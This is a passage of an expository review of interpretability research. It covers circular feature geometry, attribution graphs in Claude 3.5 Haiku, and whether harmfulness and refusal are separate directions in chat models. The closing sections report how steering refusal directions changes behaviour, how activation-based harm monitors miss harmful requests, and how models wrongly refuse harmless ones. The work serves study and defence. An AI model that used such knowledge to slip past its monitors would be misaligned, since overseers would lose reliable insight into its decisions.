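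Real data rarely meet such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest amount of information that one coordinate gives about the other, across all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. Among 1,000 groups of sparse autoencoder latents in GPT-2, weekdays ranked 9th, months 28th and years of the twentieth century 15th on a combined score. When the scores were combined differently, months fell to 105th, so the test is better at suggesting candidates than at deciding whether a feature is irreducible.

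An irreducible feature can still have parts. A point on the weekday circle has two coordinates, and an experimenter can set them to any combination, including ones that no weekday has. The test for irreducibility depends only on which combinations occur in ordinary text, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that it is statistical and doesn't involve interventions. The count curve should be irreducible in the same sense, because a single number, the character count, fixes all six coordinates.

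They did intervene separately on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answers 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly. (GPT-2 has the circle too but answers only 8, so having a circle doesn't guarantee a model can use it.) They moved the day's representation to another day's position on an ideal circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the entire layer. The circle is therefore enough to pass the day to later layers, though the averaging makes it hard to say what else the model normally uses.

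They then tried points inside and outside the circle, and concluded that Mistral encodes the day in the angle. A state off the circle can therefore still represent a day, though on this account the exact centre would not, because it has no angle.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B's activations from one day to another, either in a straight line or along the fitted curve. The answer went through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days on the straight line. The geometry of a circle may explain the jumps. On a perfect circle, Tuesday and Wednesday take up two-thirds of the arc from Monday to Thursday but only 29% of the straight line, because the angle changes fastest where the line passes closest to the centre.

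Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the model's outputs strayed from its natural ones along each path:

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar problem with a model that predicts numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made the predictions too spread out as the mean passed 500, while steering along the curve kept their spread about right.

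### The curve or the features

On one view, the real variable is the position on the curve, and the features are samples of it, like marks on a ruler. On the other, the features are basic, and the curve summarises how they overlap. Gurnee and colleagues call the two descriptions dual. At a single site, no experiment can change one without the other, because the features' activities are calculated from the point. But the views lead to different expectations:

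| | If the curve is basic | If the features are basic |
|---|---|---|
| Different training runs or tools | May divide the curve in different places | Should find the same features |
| Values between two features | Are as real as any others | Are blends of the two |
| Cleanest edits | Move along the curve | Change one feature |

The evidence on the first row is mixed. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of three sizes divide the count into very similar ranges, and they call this division "in some sense canonical". But the training penalty can also produce stable latents, and some features in the same range responded to different line widths. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and found that how weekdays were divided depended on the type. The autoencoders also used many more features than the curves have dimensions, which is easier to explain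 if the curve is basic.

Intermediate values are also weak evidence for the curve. In Mistral, "very late" on a weekday lies closer to the next day on the circle, and "very early" closer to the day before, but a blend of two day features could produce the same positions.

Wurgaft and colleagues show that editing activations along the curve works better than editing them along a straight line. This result is also compatible with the view that features are basic, because turning neighbouring features up and down in sequence could produce the same path. In a more informative experiment, they searched for activations that would move the model's answers through a natural sequence, without requiring the activations to stay on the curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were only 0.47 and 0.24.

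Todd and colleagues provide the best reason not to identify the variable with a simple curve. They trained a small set of extra weights to bring Llama's count closer to an ideal helix, without telling the model where lines should break. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. But when they copied the improved helix coordinates back into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. The training must have also changed something outside the helix's three dimensions that affects line breaks.

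The same pattern appeared with months. According to earlier work by Feucht and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B turns June into 6 and adds with the same periodic terms it uses for ordinary addition, so it doesn't do the sum on the circle of twelve months. Sharpening these terms raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, but copying the sharpened terms into the original model gave only 37.3%.

The curve is the better description of the character count because it is simpler. One rotation covers what a boundary head does at every count, while the features need a separate weight for each pair. This argument applies only where researchers can find a curve. Gurnee and colleagues had to rely on features alone for the more semantic steps, such as choosing the word "aluminum".

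## From Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku: grouped features and the links between them

Researchers who study facts about US states have worked with groups of features, because a state isn't an amount and there is no obvious curve to look for. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of both.

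In the researchers' diagram, an arrow from a box for "Texas" to a box for "say Austin" represents a causal relation. The "Texas" box is a supernode, a set of features that the researchers grouped by hand and treat as one, so it relates to those features as a whole to its parts.

### Replacing the MLPs

The method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Most MLP neurons are polysemantic, so the first step is to train a substitute with more readable units. Where a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the vector it is given, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features stand in for a step of the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and at every later one. For layer 10, the substitute output is

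ŷ₁₀ = sum, over all active features in layers 1 to 10, of activity × that feature's output vector for layer 10

The largest cross-layer transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%.

Errors also build up from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer research model with their best transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right without being very confident.

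For any single prompt, they therefore make two corrections. At each layer and position, they add an "error node" equal to the difference between the real MLP's output and the transcoder's. They also freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute them in different steps.

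The resulting diagram, an attribution graph, leaves out a good deal:

- **Errors.** An error node affects other nodes but has no inputs of its own, so tracing stops there. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" in the 18-layer model, features and tokens supplied 80% of the input to the nodes that mattered, but only 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced all the way back to the prompt.
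- **Attention.** The graph includes the information that heads move between tokens, but not why they attended where they did. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" and leaves out the match between the two "Aunts".
- **Silent features.** Sometimes the model gives an answer because one feature has suppressed another. By default, the suppressed feature isn't in the graph.
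- **Pruning.** Researchers usually remove about 90% of the nodes to make the graph readable, which costs about 20% of the behaviour explained.

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a library that now lets other groups check such work on any model with trained transcoders. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

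### What a link measures

A link between two features is a product:

link from s to t = activity of s × weight from s to t

The weight adds up every linear route by which the output vectors of s reach the input direction of t, either directly along the residual stream or through attention heads that copy them to another token. It excludes routes through a third feature, because those have links of their own. Freezing both attention and rescaling makes the remaining routes linear.

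Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so the link contributes 2 to the "say Austin" feature's input. If "say a capital" adds 1.5, "Dallas" 0.5 and an error node 0.5, the total input is 4.5. The "say Austin" feature fires if this total exceeds its threshold.

The arrow can be read in two ways, like "contribution" in the modular addition network. The activity of the "Texas" feature is a cause of the activity of "say Austin", and the number 2 is part of the input to "say Austin" because it is one of that input's four terms.

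The Dallas graph has these main routes:

- "Dallas" promotes "Texas", which promotes "say Austin".
- "Capital" promotes "say a capital", which also promotes "say Austin".
- "Texas" and "say a capital" each promote the answer directly as well.
- "Dallas" has a direct link to "Austin" that skips the state. This is the shortcut.

The last arrow, from "say Austin" to the answer, tells us little, since researchers call something a "say Austin" feature because it promotes that word. The arrow from "Texas" to "say Austin" is more informative, because researchers can identify a Texas feature from the texts that activate it. (They also sometimes look at a feature's links when they label it, which makes the label a bit less independent of the graph.)

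### Putting "Texas" together

Ameisen and colleagues explain grouping with a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, whose acronym the 18-layer model completes correctly. Three features are active on "Digital", each for different spellings or contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features promote the same later features, so the researchers group them.

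Researchers have no fixed rule for grouping features. Depending on what they want to show, they may group features that respond to similar text, promote similar words or have similar links. Ideally, the features in a group promote each other and push later features in the same direction. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features on their output vectors or their links, but no automatic method covered all the cases they needed.

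Features in the same group can therefore differ quite a lot. One of the Texas features responds to text about law and government in Texas, a topic that is irrelevant to this prompt but could matter for another. In a graph about Michael Jordan's sport, one group includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

Some grouping is necessary because individual features are often too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. If "say during" is something the model computes, it is spread over many features, and different ones are active on different prompts.

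By Woodward's standard, a group of features acts as one variable only if its total activation has the same effect however it is divided among the members. Two Texas features with equal weights to the "say Austin" feature would meet this standard for naming the capital. But if only one of them, a feature about Texas law, feeds a later feature for legal terms, the pair acts as two variables for talking about law.

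An experimenter could check this by changing how the total is divided among the group's members while keeping the total fixed. They could also copy the group's values from a prompt about Houston, which shouldn't change the answer, since Houston is also in Texas. Or they could remove the group and see whether the state can still be recovered from the remaining activations. Lindsey and colleagues changed whole groups at once in the Dallas experiments, so their results don't settle whether the members are interchangeable. But they chose the groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the membership to get a better result.

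### Swapping Texas for California

The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Haiku itself. They first inhibited one group at a time. Inhibiting "Dallas" lowered "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" lowered "say a capital" but hardly changed "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", Haiku gave words that weren't capitals. The state and the request for a capital therefore affect the answer through routes that can be changed separately.

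To swap Texas for California, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching group of California features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas group and switched on the California group, and the model answered "Sacramento". Other swaps also changed the answer, but they needed a larger injection when the new features didn't represent a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit.

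The interventions were strong. To inhibit a group, the researchers set its features to a negative multiple of their original values, although transcoder features are never negative on real text. Ameisen and colleagues say that the features they switch on often need values well above their usual range. Grant and colleagues cite the Haiku experiments, which multiplied feature values by up to 15, as a reason to worry that interventions may push a model into states outside its natural range.

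Ameisen and colleagues suspect they need such large values because their features capture only part of each mechanism. If the model's Texas signal has a strength of 10 and the group accounts for 6, setting the group to zero leaves 4, which only a negative value can cancel. If so, the need for a negative value is evidence that the group is incomplete. The shortcut from "Dallas" could also be responsible, since it still promotes "Austin" during the swap. Because the California features may have been stronger than normal, the answer "Sacramento" doesn't show how much the shortcut matters in an ordinary run.

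The researchers' method of intervening guarantees some of the confirmations. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and adding all its output vectors during a run could count its effect twice, since what it writes to layer 2 may already change what layer 3 produces. To avoid this, the researchers calculate the altered MLP outputs in advance up to a chosen layer, hold them fixed, and let the model run freely only after that layer. They also keep the attention patterns fixed. Within the fixed range, the direct effect of one feature on another must then agree with the graph. The effects in later layers are the real test, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the model's final answer.

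Across 20 prompts in the 18-layer model, the graph's estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second feature of ablating the first. In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the substitute model and the original. The effects one layer later were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so short routes in these graphs are more trustworthy than long ones.

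The "Sacramento" result is good evidence that the California group is a cause of the answer. It is weaker evidence that the group represents the state, because those features might just be associated with Sacramento. An experimenter could test this by injecting the same features into a prompt that asks for the state's largest city. If they represent the state, the model should answer "Los Angeles".

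### Members in different layers

Two features in the same layer can't cause each other, for the same reason that latents at one site can't. But a supernode may contain features from several layers, so an early Texas feature may be a cause of a later one while both are parts of the "Texas" supernode.

Suppose the early feature has an activity of 4, and the later feature's activity is 1 plus half of that, or 3. The group's total is then 7. Setting the early feature to zero immediately lowers the total by 4. This drop is constitutive, because the early feature's activity is part of the total. When the later layer runs, the later feature falls from 3 to 1, which lowers the total by another 2. This second drop is causal. An experimenter could prevent it by holding the later feature at 3, but the total would still fall by 4.

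This isn't a contradiction, since attention heads in GPT-2 can likewise act on one another and belong to the same mechanism. It does affect how researchers should calculate the arrows between groups. Ameisen and colleagues use a weighted average in which a member counts for less if more of its input comes from inside its own group. In the table, two Texas features receive different shares of their input from three places:

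| | From "Dallas" | From other outside nodes | From inside the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Texas feature | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Later Texas feature | 10% | 10% | 80% |

A plain average would put the link from "Dallas" to "Texas" at 35%. The weighted average is (1 × 60 + 0.2 × 10) / 1.2, or about 52%. The higher figure is reasonable because the later feature depends on "Dallas" mostly through the early one.

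Researchers could instead draw a separate box for each layer, such as "Texas, layer 8" and "Texas, layer 12". The diagram would then show every causal step, and a reader could predict what happens if someone edits only the early features. But it would be much larger and full of boxes with the same label, most of which do the same job.

Grouping features from different layers into one box can also create loops in the diagram that the model doesn't have. With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" activates Copenhagen features, which activate a Denmark feature. Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other across layers. If you draw one box for each place, the arrows between the boxes go both ways, although every step in the model goes from an earlier layer to a later one.

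Grouping the Texas features in one box seems right when the question is whether the model uses the state at all, and separate boxes seem right when someone wants to edit only some of the layers. Interventions on whole groups suit the first question. If all of a group's features lie within the range of layers held fixed, the experimenter sets each feature directly, so the earlier ones cannot change the later ones.

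### One feature or a chain

For the Copenhagen prompt, the number of steps depends on the type of graph. The per-layer graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph replaces them all with layer 1 features that write to many later layers.

If the model simply carried a vector forward, a single feature would be the obvious way to describe it, because the vector stays in the residual stream without further computation by the MLPs. Its value at each layer is also a cause of its value at the next, but this is true of everything in the residual stream, so drawing an arrow for it at every layer would add no information.

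The argument for a chain is that the model often adds to the vector as it carries it forward. In many models, the running total grows exponentially through the layers, and submodules read it only after dividing it by its size. Suppose a Copenhagen vector has length 2 when the total has length 10. If the total grows to length 40 and the vector stays the same, its share falls from 20% to 5%. To keep the information easy to read, later MLPs have to write more of it. Each of these additions is a separate computation that an experimenter could block.

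Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their convention hides this. If an early feature in the original model prompts a later MLP to write "Copenhagen" again, the cross-layer version has the early feature write it both times. They say the cross-layer graph is unfaithful to the original model to the extent that the model contains the back-and-forth between Copenhagen and Denmark.

In return, the graphs are shorter and have fewer gaps. If a per-layer transcoder misses one feature in a chain of seven, nobody can trace the path past that point. These are the figures for two graphs from the 18-layer model:

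| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length, capital-city analogy | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Share of important inputs explained, "Examiner interviews" | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Share of influence traced back to the prompt, "Examiner interviews" | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The last two rows show that the gain comes from whole paths, where the per-layer version leaves much more unexplained. Both versions explain individual steps about equally well.

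The difference matters most for editing. Someone who sees a single Copenhagen feature on the graph might expect to erase the information by removing the vector that feature wrote in layer 1. Removing the vector after later MLPs have used it leaves their additions in place, while removing it before they run may prevent those additions. An experimenter could test which description fits by removing the vector in a middle layer and checking whether it reappears, which would mean that something else is also supplying it.

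### Sparse feature circuits and coactive modules

Before attribution graphs, Marks and colleagues drew similar diagrams in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They used the latents of sparse autoencoders as nodes, along with error terms for what the autoencoders miss. They estimated each latent's indirect effect on the output from gradients, averaged over a set of prompts for one task, and kept the latents above a threshold. An attribution graph instead covers one prompt and gives the direct effect of one feature on the next. Selecting latents by their effect on the output can leave out earlier causes, as in the Pythia-70M circuit for numbered lists, where a layer 3 feature had seemed to have none.

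Marks and colleagues tested their circuits for faithfulness and completeness, much as Wang and colleagues did for GPT-2. They also edited a classifier that had learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender. When they removed latents that a human judged irrelevant to the profession, the classifier relied less on gender. This shows that the latents helped cause the biased guesses, though they need not form a single variable for gender.

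Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, wanted to group features without so much work by hand. They ran Gemma 2 2B on prompts such as "The capital city of China is", preceded by three examples with other countries, and built groups as follows:

1. At each layer, keep the five most active sparse autoencoder latents at every token.
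2. Link two latents in neighbouring layers if their activities across the prompt have a correlation above 0.9.
3. Drop latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text.
4. Treat each set of latents that remain connected as a candidate module.

These links are correlations, and high correlations arise easily. If two latents fire only on the word "China", their correlation across the prompt is exactly 1, whether or not either affects the other. The autoencoders take the residual stream as input, so a vector that the model merely carries forward can produce a linked latent at every layer. The China module spans nearly all the layers, and this may be partly because the autoencoders detect the same vector at many of them.

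(A later project, Deng and Jin, in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, builds coactivation networks within single MLP layers of Gemma 3. Those links join features in the same layer, so they can't be causal at all.)

The evidence about causes comes from the interventions. Ablating the China module lowered "Beijing" from a probability of 97% and made "Madrid" the top answer at 39%, followed by Warsaw and Rome. This resembles what happened in Haiku without "Dallas", where the model still named a capital but lost track of which one. Deng and colleagues then ablated the module for what the prompt asked about and amplified another one. The table shows how often the model gave the answer that fitted the new module:

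| Task | New concept (such as Nigeria) | New relation (such as currency) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing verbs (past tense, antonym and so on) | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The country results show, as the Sacramento swap doesn't, that a module can carry more than an association with one capital. On a prompt that asked for China's currency, the same Nigeria module produced "Abuja" when combined with the module for capitals and "English" when combined with the module for languages. A module that carried only an association with Abuja couldn't have produced "English". The country modules therefore act much like a single variable with several uses. The verb modules mostly don't, and ablating them also lowered the model's accuracy on all three tasks to between 63% and 73%.

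The success rates are somewhat inflated because Deng and colleagues chose among the candidate modules by hand, partly by checking which ones changed the answers sensibly when ablated. For country facts and translation, they kept only the latents that a concept's modules shared across questions. They did test steering with differently worded prompts, which makes it less likely that the modules depend on the original wording. Automatic descriptions of the latents were little help in choosing modules, since none of the descriptions for the Spain modules mentioned Spain.

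They also compared each country module with its single most influential latent. Steering with that latent alone succeeded 83% of the time for concepts and for relations, and 75% of the time for both together. Deng and colleagues conclude that the model represents a concept across many features. But a module usually spans several layers, while a single latent belongs to one, so the comparison changes the number of layers as well as the number of features. Repeating an edit at every layer also stops the model from restoring what the first edit removed. A fairer test would compare one latent with several from the same layer.

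## Harmfulness and refusal in chat models: one feature or two

When a chat model declines a harmful request, researchers can usually tell from its activations both that the request is harmful and that the model is about to refuse. The harmfulness feature might be a cause of the refusal feature, a part of it, or the same feature. Alternatively, the wording of the request might produce each feature separately.

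Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in the residual stream accounts for much of the refusal behaviour of chat models. Later researchers often assumed that this direction also represents harmfulness. Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so this assumption has to be tested on the exceptions, which are harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

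### Two tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected cases in which Llama2-chat-7B, Llama3-instruct-8B or Qwen2-instruct-7B refused a harmless request or answered a harmful one. Llama3, for example, refused to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a question about finance.

A chat model receives each request inside a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the user's words. Zhao and colleagues read the residual stream at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template. Both positions can attend to the whole request, so the residual stream at either one can hold information about all of it.

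At each layer and position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused, and did the same for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored the activation h of each mistaken request:

s = cos(h, average for refused harmful) − cos(h, average for answered harmless)

A positive score means that the request looks more like a refused harmful one.

| | Last token of the request | Last token of the template |
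|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Mostly positive | Mostly negative |
| Harmless but refused | Mostly negative | Mostly positive |

The score correlates with harmfulness at the first position and with the model's behaviour at the second. In Llama2, the pattern at the template token appears only in later layers.

The difference between the two averages at the request's last token gives a harmfulness direction, and the difference at the template's last token gives a refusal direction. On Llama2 their cosine similarity averages about 0.1. This low similarity doesn't by itself show that there are two features. Zhao and colleagues calculated both directions from largely the same kinds of request, so the main difference is the token, and a network could store one property along different directions at different tokens. The evidence for the labels "harmfulness" and "refusal" comes from interventions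 and from requests that the model wrongly accepted or refused.

Harmfulness and refusal may each consist of several features. Zhao and colleagues also calculated separate directions for each category of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to the harmfulness directions for other categories. The corresponding average for refusal directions was 0.89. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to split refusal directions into latents shared across categories and latents specific to one category. These latents are parts of a refusal direction, just as "physicist" is part of the "Einstein" direction.

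### A question about harm

Adding either direction to the activations can make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, though the harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models. Since both edits have the same effect, this experiment can't distinguish the two features.

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the two features predict opposite replies. After a harmless request, they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The right answer is "No". An edit that makes the request seem harmful should change the model's answer to "Certainly", but one that only makes the model more inclined to refuse should leave it at "No". On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction changed the answer and the refusal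 direction generally didn't. Results were similar on Llama3 and with other wordings of the question.

The comparison isn't quite clean, because the two edits differ in site as well as direction. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token, since adding it to the request alone had almost no effect. The refusal direction may also just favour words like "No". When they subtracted it on harmless requests, the answer tended to become "Certainly", and there is no reason why a weaker inclination to refuse should make a harmless request seem harmful.

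The result has replicated only in part. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that a harmfulness direction changed 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5-14B. It also changed 23% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in a stricter test that used random directions of the same length as a control, it changed none and pushed the model slightly towards "safe".

The split between the two tokens has held up better. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested it on 15 models, using requests that one model refuses and another answers. For models A and B, let π(A) be the probability that A's score is higher on a request that only A refused than on one that only B refused, and define π(B) the other way round. Their statistic is

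Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

If the two models' scores measure the same property of the request, and that property is higher on A's refusals 70% of the time, then it is higher on B's refusals 30% of the time and Π is 0. If each model's score is instead higher on that model's own refusals 70% of the time, Π is 0.4. As a benchmark, using each model's probability of opening with a refusal as its score gave a Π of 0.45 to 0.49.

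Mishra and colleagues conclude that readings at the request's last token are largely independent of a model's own decision whether to refuse, while readings at the template's last token vary with it. They note that an inclination to refuse shared by all the models could also make the readings at the request's last token look independent of each model's decision.

### Perpendicular directions can still interact

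Harmfulness and refusal could still affect each other even if the cosine between their directions is near 0. Perpendicular directions don't overlap at the site where they are compared, but later layers can still use one to compute the other.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter standard that they call representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it over a set of layers if, at every one of those layers,

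cos(x, λ) = cos(x with μ ablated, λ)

cos(x, μ) = cos(x with λ ablated, μ)

where x is the activation and the ablation applies at earlier layers too. In other words, removing either direction must not change how strongly the other one appears.

Suppose an activation has coordinates λ = 3 and μ = 4, and the next layer adds μ to λ. The new value of λ is 7, but it would stay at 3 if we ablated μ first. So μ is a cause of λ's value in the next layer, even though their directions remain perpendicular.

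(The use of cosines has a side effect. Ablating μ at the first layer leaves the λ coordinate at 3 but raises its cosine from 0.6 to 1, because the vector has become shorter. In a real activation, with thousands of dimensions, removing one direction usually changes the length very little.)

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a direction that controls refusal and is exactly perpendicular to the usual refusal direction. Ablating either one changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. Perpendicular directions can therefore affect each other, so a cosine of 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions is no evidence against harmfulness causing refusal. The experiment doesn't show that harmfulness does cause refusal, because it only compared refusal directions with each other.

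### Cause, part or common origin

The three remaining hypotheses predict different results:

| Experiment | Cause | Part | Common origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change harmfulness and let the run continue | Refusal changes after further computation | Refusal changes at once | Refusal stays the same |
| Change harmfulness but block the route to refusal | Refusal stays the same | Refusal still changes | Refusal stays the same |

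Harmfulness at the request's last token can't be part of refusal at the template's last token, because they are at different token positions. But the network might copy harmfulness to the template token, where it could be one term in the refusal reading.

There is little sign that harmfulness and refusal are one feature in the models studied most closely. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compared the harmfulness direction with the change in the residual stream that accompanies refusal. The cosine between the two was at most 0.10 in absolute value at every layer. Reblitz-Richardson examined which components write the refusal signal at the template token in OLMo-3-7B. The strongest attention head accounted for only 11.7% of the heads' effect, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. None of the top ten heads mainly copied harmfulness.

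The overlap between the harmfulness and refusal directions varies by layer and model. *HARC* (2026) finds that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of 0.98 between them at the end of the request. A high figure was almost inevitable there because both directions came from overlapping sets of prompts, but the cosine was still 0.49 while the model was reasoning. In some models, a reading along the refusal direction may therefore partly reflect harmfulness.

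The claim that the two features have a common origin but no link between them is harder to defend. Chu, Sun and Weng (*From Detection to Refusal*, 2026) used pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" and "model". They found attention heads that attend to that word when it is harmful, swapped only those heads' outputs between the runs on the two prompts, and measured how much other heads wrote along the refusal direction.

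In five of six models, putting the heads' output from the harmful run into the neutral run closed 39% to 71% of the gap between the runs. The reverse swap closed 20% to 35%. Chu and colleagues conclude that a shared earlier cause can't explain the connection, and they are right about those heads in those five models. The smaller effect of the reverse swap suggests that the request also affects refusal by other routes. Because they chose the heads for attending to a particular word, the swap may have carried the word "bomb" rather than a judgement of harm, just as the BERT subspace turned out to hold the identities of two words.

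Llama 3 was the exception, with effects of 18% and 0.7%. This is odd because the same model refused 94% of harmless requests when Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction. But they edited the whole residual stream across the request, while Chu and colleagues changed only selected heads. Harmfulness may affect refusal through different heads in Llama 3.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, come closest to blocking the route. They scored each activation by how strongly it favoured words that open a refusal over words that open an answer. Patching the attention outputs in earlier layers changed the final score. Resetting the later MLP outputs to their original values then undid much of that change, far more than resetting later attention outputs did. An experimenter couldn't undo a constitutive change in this way. But attention outputs carry much more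 than harmfulness, so the experiment shows a route from earlier attention to refusal without showing that harmfulness travels along it.

Weng and colleagues also compared 18 models before and after chat training. Harmfulness was readable before training and generally didn't become more so, while the MLPs' contribution to refusal on harmful requests grew in every model. In six reasoning models, harmfulness stayed readable throughout the reasoning, but the strong contribution to refusal appeared only just before the answer. These results are hard to explain with a single feature and fit the idea that training connects an existing harmfulness feature to a new response.

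Harmfulness can be a cause of refusal even though it often isn't enough to produce refusal by itself. When *Decided Upstream, Written Late* added the harmfulness direction at layer 10, the effect faded before reaching the output. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 towards harmful interpretations of ambiguous prompts, and the model mostly added warnings instead of refusing. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that refusal latents affect refusal more strongly than harm latents do, and describes the harm latents as indirect upstream triggers.

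Reblitz-Richardson's interchange interventions give a rough idea of how much of refusal depends on harmfulness. They patched activations between matched requests, limiting the patch to particular directions:

| Share of the full patch's effect | OLMo-3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| On refusal, harmfulness direction only | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| On refusal, broader set of moral directions | 0.24 | 0.85 |
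| On moral judgement, the same broader set | 0.66 | 0.79 |

The broader moral directions affect OLMo's judgements of right and wrong much more than its refusals, whereas in Llama they affect both. The OLMo figures come from only 42 pairs of requests, and a related comparison of the effects on judgement and refusal had a confidence interval that included zero. Still, the difference between the families is a reason not to expect the same answer for all chat models.

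The best-supported view is that harmfulness is one of several causes of refusal. The missing experiment would block the route between them while leaving both readable. On a harmless request, an experimenter could raise harmfulness at the request's last token and confirm that refusal rises at the template's last token. They could then repeat the edit while using path patching to keep whatever the template tokens receive from the request's last token at its original value. If refusal no longer rose, the first effect must have depended on that route. Zhao and colleagues left the link between the two tokens to future work. Pairs of requests that use the same words but differ in harmfulness would also help separate a judgement of harm from the detection of alarming words.

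### Monitors that read one feature

If harmfulness and refusal were the same feature, monitoring either would reveal little beyond what the model was about to do. If harmfulness were a part of refusal, a refusal monitor would detect changes in harmfulness, but mixed with changes in the other parts. If the two shared only a common origin, a harmfulness monitor would predict refusal on familiar requests but might fail on unusual ones.

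If harmfulness is a cause of refusal, a monitor that reads only harmfulness can flag requests that the model represents as harmful but answers anyway, though it can't determine whether the model will refuse. A monitor that reads only refusal mostly repeats the model's decision about whether to answer, even when that decision is wrong.

Zhao and colleagues built a monitor called Latent Guard from the score s at the request's last token, averaged over layers. It correctly classified 79% to 100% of the harmless requests that the models had refused, compared with 50% to 84% for Llama Guard 3, a separately trained safety classifier. It caught 94% of the harmful requests that Llama2 had answered, but only 59% for Llama3 and 55% for Qwen2. The Llama3 and Qwen2 versions caught about 40% of hateful text from another dataset, and over 90% after Zhao and colleagues added a small number of similar examples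 to those used to build the monitor.

Mishra and colleagues are more pessimistic. On reworded requests, a simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked harm better than Latent Guard in all 15 models. They also set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused. At that threshold, readings from the request's last token, which are more independent of the model's decision, caught fewer harmful requests than the model's refusals did. Readings from the template's last token caught 44% of harmful requests, compared with 32% for the refusals. But those readings follow the model's decision, and some of the gain came from refusals that the researchers' search for standard phrases had missed.

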